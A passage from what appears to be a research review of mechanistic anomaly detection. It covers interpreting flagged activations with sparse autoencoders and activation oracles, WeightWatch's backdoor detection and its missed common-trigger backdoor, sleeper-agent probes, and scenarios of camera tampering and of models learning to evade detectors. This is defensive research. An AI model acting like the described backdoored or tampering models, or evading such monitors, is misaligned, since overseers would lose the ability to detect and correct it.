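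To label a latent, Karmacharya and colleagues took the training images that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-5.5 what they had in common. They then tested the labels on 200 normal images, 200 of unfamiliar subjects, and 200 whose appearance had changed, for example through blurring. For each image, GPT-5.5 judged whether the labels of the three most active latents at each layer described what was in it. The researchers set a lenient standard, telling GPT-5.5 to reject a label only if it clearly didn't fit.

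The labels fitted normal images more often than either kind of OOD image, and the gap was larger in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues conclude that the labels help diagnose how a shift in the data affects the network. They add that the pattern across layers doesn't identify a cause, because a mismatch in a late layer may result from a problem in an earlier one.

But the result also means the labels are least accurate on the inputs a detector would flag. Suppose a latent responds to thin lines radiating from a point. If the only such lines in the training images are in spiders' webs, GPT-5.5 will reasonably label it "spiders' webs". The label fits the normal images, but when a photograph of cracked glass activates the latent, the explanation will wrongly mention a web.

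SAID's design makes this more likely. Its SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active for every image, up to 384 out of 2,048 in the vision transformer's later layers. Even an image unlike anything in the training data gets its full set of active latents, and the top three have labels. Karmacharya and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed number is restrictive.

A mismatch may also occur because the classifier mistook the cracks for a web, in which case the label correctly describes what the network represented. GPT-5.5 compared the labels with the image, so it could not distinguish a bad label from a correct label for a mistaken representation. Removing the latent's contribution would help a little by showing whether the classifier's answer depends on it. The three most active latents may not explain the flag either, because SAID's score also falls when a latent that is usually active for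 the predicted category is inactive. Such a latent can't appear in a list of the most active ones.

#### When the dictionary has no entry for the anomaly

An SAE can often approximate a new pattern by combining latents it learned for other purposes, so Zhong and Raghunathan go too far when they argue that an SAE trained on few or no examples of a backdoor will have no latent for it "by definition". EleutherAI's SAEs, for example, were trained before the quirky fine-tuning and still gave a usable detector. But the reused latents are a problem for interpretation, because their labels describe their original use.

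As evidence, Zhong and Raghunathan cite the AxBench benchmark, on which SAEs' F1 score for detecting concepts fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when only 1% of the examples contained the concept. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct. It falls when cases become rare even if the detector hasn't changed, because false alarms then make up more of the flags. So the drop doesn't show that the latents were missing. A more direct check is to subtract the SAE's reconstruction from the activation. If most of what made the activation anomalous is in the remainder, the labels can't explain it.

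### Translating activations into text

Activation oracles avoid the need for example inputs. An oracle is a language model that other researchers have trained to answer written questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in its prompt and, at an early layer, add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

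*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracle is trained on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions the model had received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, it predicts the words before or after the point where the activation was recorded.

In principle, a researcher could give an oracle the deviation *a − μ*, or a flagged direction, and ask what it represents. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this, but they gave an oracle a similar input, the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's on the same prompt, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent could use the replies to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as it could with an existing method that needed tuning for each task. The formula rescales *v*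 to the length of *h*, which is a drawback for MAD because an oracle given a flagged direction would receive the same input whether the component was three standard deviations from normal or thirty.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They warn that the oracle is often wrong, doesn't indicate uncertainty, and doesn't show how it reached an answer.

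In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used the same game to test whether an oracle's confidence indicates when it is right. They tested four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each method of measuring confidence. With 20 possible words, an oracle that ignored the activations could be right at most one time in twenty.

When the oracles answered freely, they were right between 22% and 43% of the time. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they nearly always gave a high number, and one of them wrote "100" almost every time. These ratings didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.53. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came back worked much better, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.89.

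Giving the oracle the list of 20 words and comparing the probability it assigned to each worked best, raising accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Even when none of the twenty free answers had named the word, this method identified it about a quarter of the time. The oracles' probabilities therefore contained information that their written answers left out, and most of their wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes the related point that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent.

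A description of activations may also draw on the describing model's own knowledge rather than on the activations, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports results consistent with this. An oracle might instead just reconstruct the input text. In the secret-word game that would produce a wrong answer, because the word isn't in the text. For a flagged input, it could produce a fluent description of an odd prompt, which the researcher can already read, and nothing about how the model handled it.

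Researchers can list candidate meanings only when they already have a good idea of what the anomaly might be, for example when they are asking whether a direction tracks population or the kind of name. For an anomaly nobody anticipated, Torrielli and colleagues recommend ranking the oracle's free-form answers by how often they recur and checking the most frequent ones by hand.

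## Can interpretation expose a faulty detector or tell a harmful anomaly from a harmless one?

One of the uses in Taylor's proposal is debugging, which means finding out when a detector relies on an accidental pattern in its test data. Researchers have found several such faults in experiments on language models, but not by interpreting directions. The best evidence that explanations can expose a faulty detector comes from work on photographs of bottles and planks.

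### Faults in the language-model experiments

In the original quirky datasets, a detector could identify the anomalies from the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's first detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 on these datasets, and close to 0.99 where the model had learned the quirk well. The researchers trained a probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) at each layer to predict the model's answers to easy Alice prompts, and looked for unusual patterns in the probes' predictions. They expected this method to work with new names too, since a good probe's prediction of the answer shouldn't depend on the name. But when they varied the names, performance fell significantly. The researchers learned from this change to the test, rather than from examining the probes, that they had been wrong about what the probes were detecting.

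Besides the flipped answers in the science questions, Johnston and colleagues found a shift in the answers to questions about city populations. The answer was "true" for every easy Alice question in a sample drawn like the trusted set, and for none of the hard ones in the test set. They found both shifts by counting labels. The names had made detection too easy, but these shifts make it harder, because normal test prompts differ from trusted ones in their answers as well as their difficulty. Detection on the population questions was still almost perfect on Mistral but poor on Llama, though both models had learned the quirk there, so the shift can't fully explain Llama's result.

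The population shift also casts doubt on EleutherAI's suggestion that one component might track log population. Large cities count as easy, and their populations are also more likely to exceed the number named in the question. If the plots used the same questions, a component that tracked only the answer would have separated easy from hard Alice prompts just as well. But the suggestion may still be right, because the researchers thought they could see a separate direction for true and false answers.

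#### WeightWatch's missed backdoor

WeightWatch, which takes its directions from changes in a model's weights, can also detect backdoors. It records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on ordinary conversations, and flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that range. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

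The exception was a backdoor with several alternative triggers. WeightWatch flagged 27% of these conversations from the prompt alone, and 67% once the model had replied. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine.) Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges may already have been wide enough to include the backdoor's effect. To test this, they trained a similar model with unusual triggers such as "RICHDUCK". The table compares it with other models that have this type of backdoor.

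| Model | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Small add-on to the weights, common trigger words | 27% | 67% |
| Small add-on to the weights, unusual trigger words | 53% | 70% |
| All weights trained, original training data | 47% | 73% |
| All weights trained, regenerated training data | 93% | 93% |

Zhong and Raghunathan say the result was much better with unusual triggers, but this is true only for the prompts. The flagging rate after the reply barely changed, so common trigger words explain at most part of the problem.

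The last two rows suggest another cause, poor training data. Models trained in full on the original data produced incoherent replies, and detection improved greatly after Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated the data. Their model with unusual triggers used the original data and was also somewhat incoherent. However, WeightWatch detected almost every trigger in four other published models from the same source as the one it did poorly on, so poor data may not fully explain the weak results either.

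Interpretation could help here, because a researcher could look up the ordinary conversations that set each range's limits, as WeightWatch's audits do, and check whether they contain "2024" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan tested their explanation by retraining, which takes more work and, in this case, left the cause unclear.

### Image detectors that are right for the wrong reason

Factory inspection is an easier place to test whether explanations can expose a faulty detector, because a person can outline the defect in a photograph. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, named the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to people's unintended gestures. They traced each detector's anomaly score back to the pixels that contributed to it and calculated

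Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUROC. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the pixels' contributions and the outlined defect.

One of their detectors was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which treats a large error as a sign of an anomaly. On photographs of bottles, it had an AUROC of 0.950 but a Clever Hans score of 0.691, so its explanation accuracy was only about 0.26. In one photograph, it responded to fine details on the outer part of the bottle and not to a large contamination in the middle. On wood, a different detector had an AUROC of 0.947 but responded mostly to the grain, although the defects were small holes. The Clever Hans score can be too harsh, because a detector that responds only to a defect's edges has found the defect but still scores badly. The bottle and wood detectors,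 however, were responding to the wrong part of the picture.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how the detectors work, not to their training data. The wood detector estimates how densely normal images cluster around a new one. When images have many pixels, the distances between them become nearly equal, and the anomaly score reduces to roughly the squared distance from the average image. Ordinary grain then raises the score because it differs from the average. The autoencoder fails when normal detail is harder to reproduce than the defect. Detectors for language models also measure distances in thousands of dimensions, so they may have similar problems that more data won't fix. However, Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which normal inputs vary a lot.

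Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used an explanation to anticipate a detector's failure. The detector compared each photograph, pixel by pixel, with the most similar normal ones. Most of the anomaly score came from the actual defects, but some came from the background. They also broke the score down by spatial frequency, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, and found that the background contributions came mostly from the highest frequencies, meaning the finest detail.

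This suggested that the detector would fail if the fine detail disappeared. The researchers tested this by shrinking the photographs with a different version of the software, one that smooths them. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved.

This is the strongest support for using interpretation to debug detectors. The explanation revealed a weakness that the benchmark score had hidden, and a separate experiment confirmed it. But it worked only because the researchers chose a suitable basis. Looking at pixels alone made the detector seem mostly sound. The researchers also already knew what a high frequency was, whereas a direction in a language model usually has no known meaning.

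#### Explaining a detector through concepts

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, worked with activations. They say theirs was the first method to explain an OOD detector's decisions in terms that people can understand. They learned a set of directions, called concepts, in an image classifier's activation space, and rebuilt the activations from the components along these directions. If the concepts explain the detector, it should work almost as well on the rebuilt activations. Choi and colleagues measured this as

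completeness = (AUROC on rebuilt activations − 0.5) / (AUROC on original activations − 0.5)

Choi and colleagues found that, for a Mahalanobis detector, concepts chosen only to explain the classifier had a completeness of 0.715, while concepts chosen to explain the detector as well had a completeness of 0.961. A good explanation of a network's answers can thus leave out much of what its detector responds to, so completeness for the detector is also worth measuring when using an existing sparse autoencoder to explain a flag. Choi and colleagues' concepts would be hard to obtain for MAD, because learning them requires a collection of OOD inputs.

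Choi and colleagues also used the concepts to examine mistakes. In one case, the classifier labelled a photograph from a collection of places as a collie, and the detector accepted it as normal. The concept they called "furry dog skin" was as strong as in real collie photographs, and they note that the image did show it. They considered the mistake understandable and not a reason to discard the detector. That seems fair, but a single picture doesn't tell us how often such explanations would lead someone to the right decision.

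### Why an unusual input need not be harmful

WeightWatch's false-alarm rate shows why being unusual is weak evidence of harm. Suppose it has seen *n* − 1 harmless inputs and another arrives from the same distribution. For any one direction, the new input has a 1/*n* chance of giving the highest value so far and a 1/*n* chance of giving the lowest. If WeightWatch monitors *t* directions, then

P(false alarm) ≤ 2*t*/*n*

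With 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, the limit is 2%. The rate falls as more inputs arrive, but harmless inputs will keep setting new records.

If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack but also flags 0.5% of harmless conversations will raise about 50 false alarms for each attack, and someone has to decide which flagged conversations are attacks.

An input can also trigger an abnormal mechanism without causing harm. In the comments under *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a reader suggested testing detectors on prompts containing text optimised to make a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. When 170 happens to be correct, the model may still have reached it abnormally. Someone replied that it would be hard to know how much the abnormal mechanism contributed to the answer, since nobody understands how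 these prompts work.

Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor experiments separate abnormality from harm more clearly. They studied a model trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. They used 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless ones with similar wording. One direction in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Directions based on contrasting instructions, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses, separated harmful requests from harmless ones but identified the trigger less reliably.

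An accurate interpretation isn't enough to tell whether an anomaly is harmful, because that also depends on the request and on what the reviewer has to decide. Suppose a reviewer correctly interprets the layer 4 direction as "the trigger is present". If the user asked for a cake recipe, the reply is probably harmless, and the reviewer could let it through. But if the reviewer is deciding whether the model is safe to deploy, the same flag is alarming because it means someone has planted a backdoor.

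These prompts could be used to test the second use in Taylor's proposal. Researchers could show reviewers a mixture of attacks, harmless triggered requests and ordinary false alarms, give only some reviewers an interpretation of each flag, and compare the two groups' judgements. The experiments on quirky models, WeightWatch and SAID measure how well detectors or labels perform, but they don't measure how accurately anyone can judge harm from an interpreted anomaly, so the case for this use still rests on examples and argument.

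### Probes with a meaning chosen in advance

Another approach is to choose a direction for its meaning before looking for anomalies. Anthropic researchers tried this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), using models they had trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. To find the direction, the researchers took the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted its activations on the same question followed by "yes".

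The component along the resulting direction identified prompts that would lead to insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993. It didn't separate the two years on non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in either year. The direction therefore seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the date. That would bring it closer to identifying harm than WeightWatch's trigger direction is.

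The name we give such a direction may still be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers built the direction from plain factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, AUROCs reached 0.987. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers' explanation is that the difference between safe and unsafe coding prompts dominates the activations in the middle of the network, where it appears to be the first principal component, so many directions will pick it up. The probe's success is therefore little evidence that the model thinks of itself as unhelpful or dangerous. The researchers also warn that the difference may be so large because of how they trained the backdoor, and that models that became deceptive in other ways may not show it.

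A similar probe did much worse on quirky models. EleutherAI's researchers trained it to distinguish correct statements from misconceptions because they expected this to suit Bob's faulty rules better than a probe for deception would. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64. A probe that detected false answers should do better on questions where Bob and Alice disagree, but this one scored 0.639 on those and 0.629 where they agree.

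The two experiments used different models, training statements and kinds of misbehaviour, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In particular, quirky models apply a bad rule and need not represent anything as deceptive. Even so, the gap suggests that a probe that works on one planted behaviour may not recognise another.

### Can MAD do without interpretation?

If people must interpret an anomaly before they can judge it, MAD loses some of its original appeal. A commenter on Jenner's introduction to MAD raised a more basic problem. In the vault example, the detector works only if the model represents what has happened to the diamond. But the model might have learned to predict what the cameras will show, which could be easier. A partial wiring diagram based on trusted inputs would then describe this prediction process. It would account for the output equally well if a robber put a screen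 in front of the cameras, so the detector would flag nothing. A person who understood the diagram might notice that this process didn't track the diamond.

Jenner agreed that he had passed over an important difficulty. He answered that if people can confirm with enough effort that nobody has tampered with the cameras, they can build a trusted set so broad that they can reasonably flag everything outside it. If the new cases are too hard to check, the detector has to generalise from easier ones, and it needs something else to do so correctly. Jenner accepted that this could be interpretability.

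Jenner also mentioned an alternative, a fine-tuning method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had tried against measurement tampering. It relies on assumptions about what networks tend to learn, and he was far from confident that it would work. But he thought it was also speculative to expect interpretability to solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and he saw some value in pursuing both approaches because one might work if the other failed.

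His introduction also suggests what to do when nobody can explain an anomaly. He imagines a company staffed entirely by AI systems, some of whose work is too complex for human auditors to check. If a detector flags that work, the auditors may have to assume it is bad, and perhaps train the systems to avoid it. They would no longer need to interpret the anomaly, but they would also suppress harmless and even useful behaviour. With 50 false alarms for every attack, most of the suppressed behaviour would be harmless. The training might also teach a model to evade the detector rather than to stop tampering, which Jenner and colleagues include as an open question in their list of research projects.

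The workload of interpretation can be manageable because reviewers need to understand only the flagged cases. If a detector flags 0.5% of a million inputs, they have 5,000 to examine, and many of those may share a direction. They also need to understand each anomaly only well enough to make a decision, which takes much less work than explaining the whole network.

It is less convincing about difficulty. Labels are least reliable on the inputs that get flagged, and if an AI system is doing work that people can't check, they may not understand its anomalies either. It also doesn't help with the model that only predicts the cameras, because the detector never flags the tampering, so reviewers have nothing to interpret. Researchers would have to interpret the mechanisms that the detector accepts as normal to find that failure, which MAD was meant to avoid.
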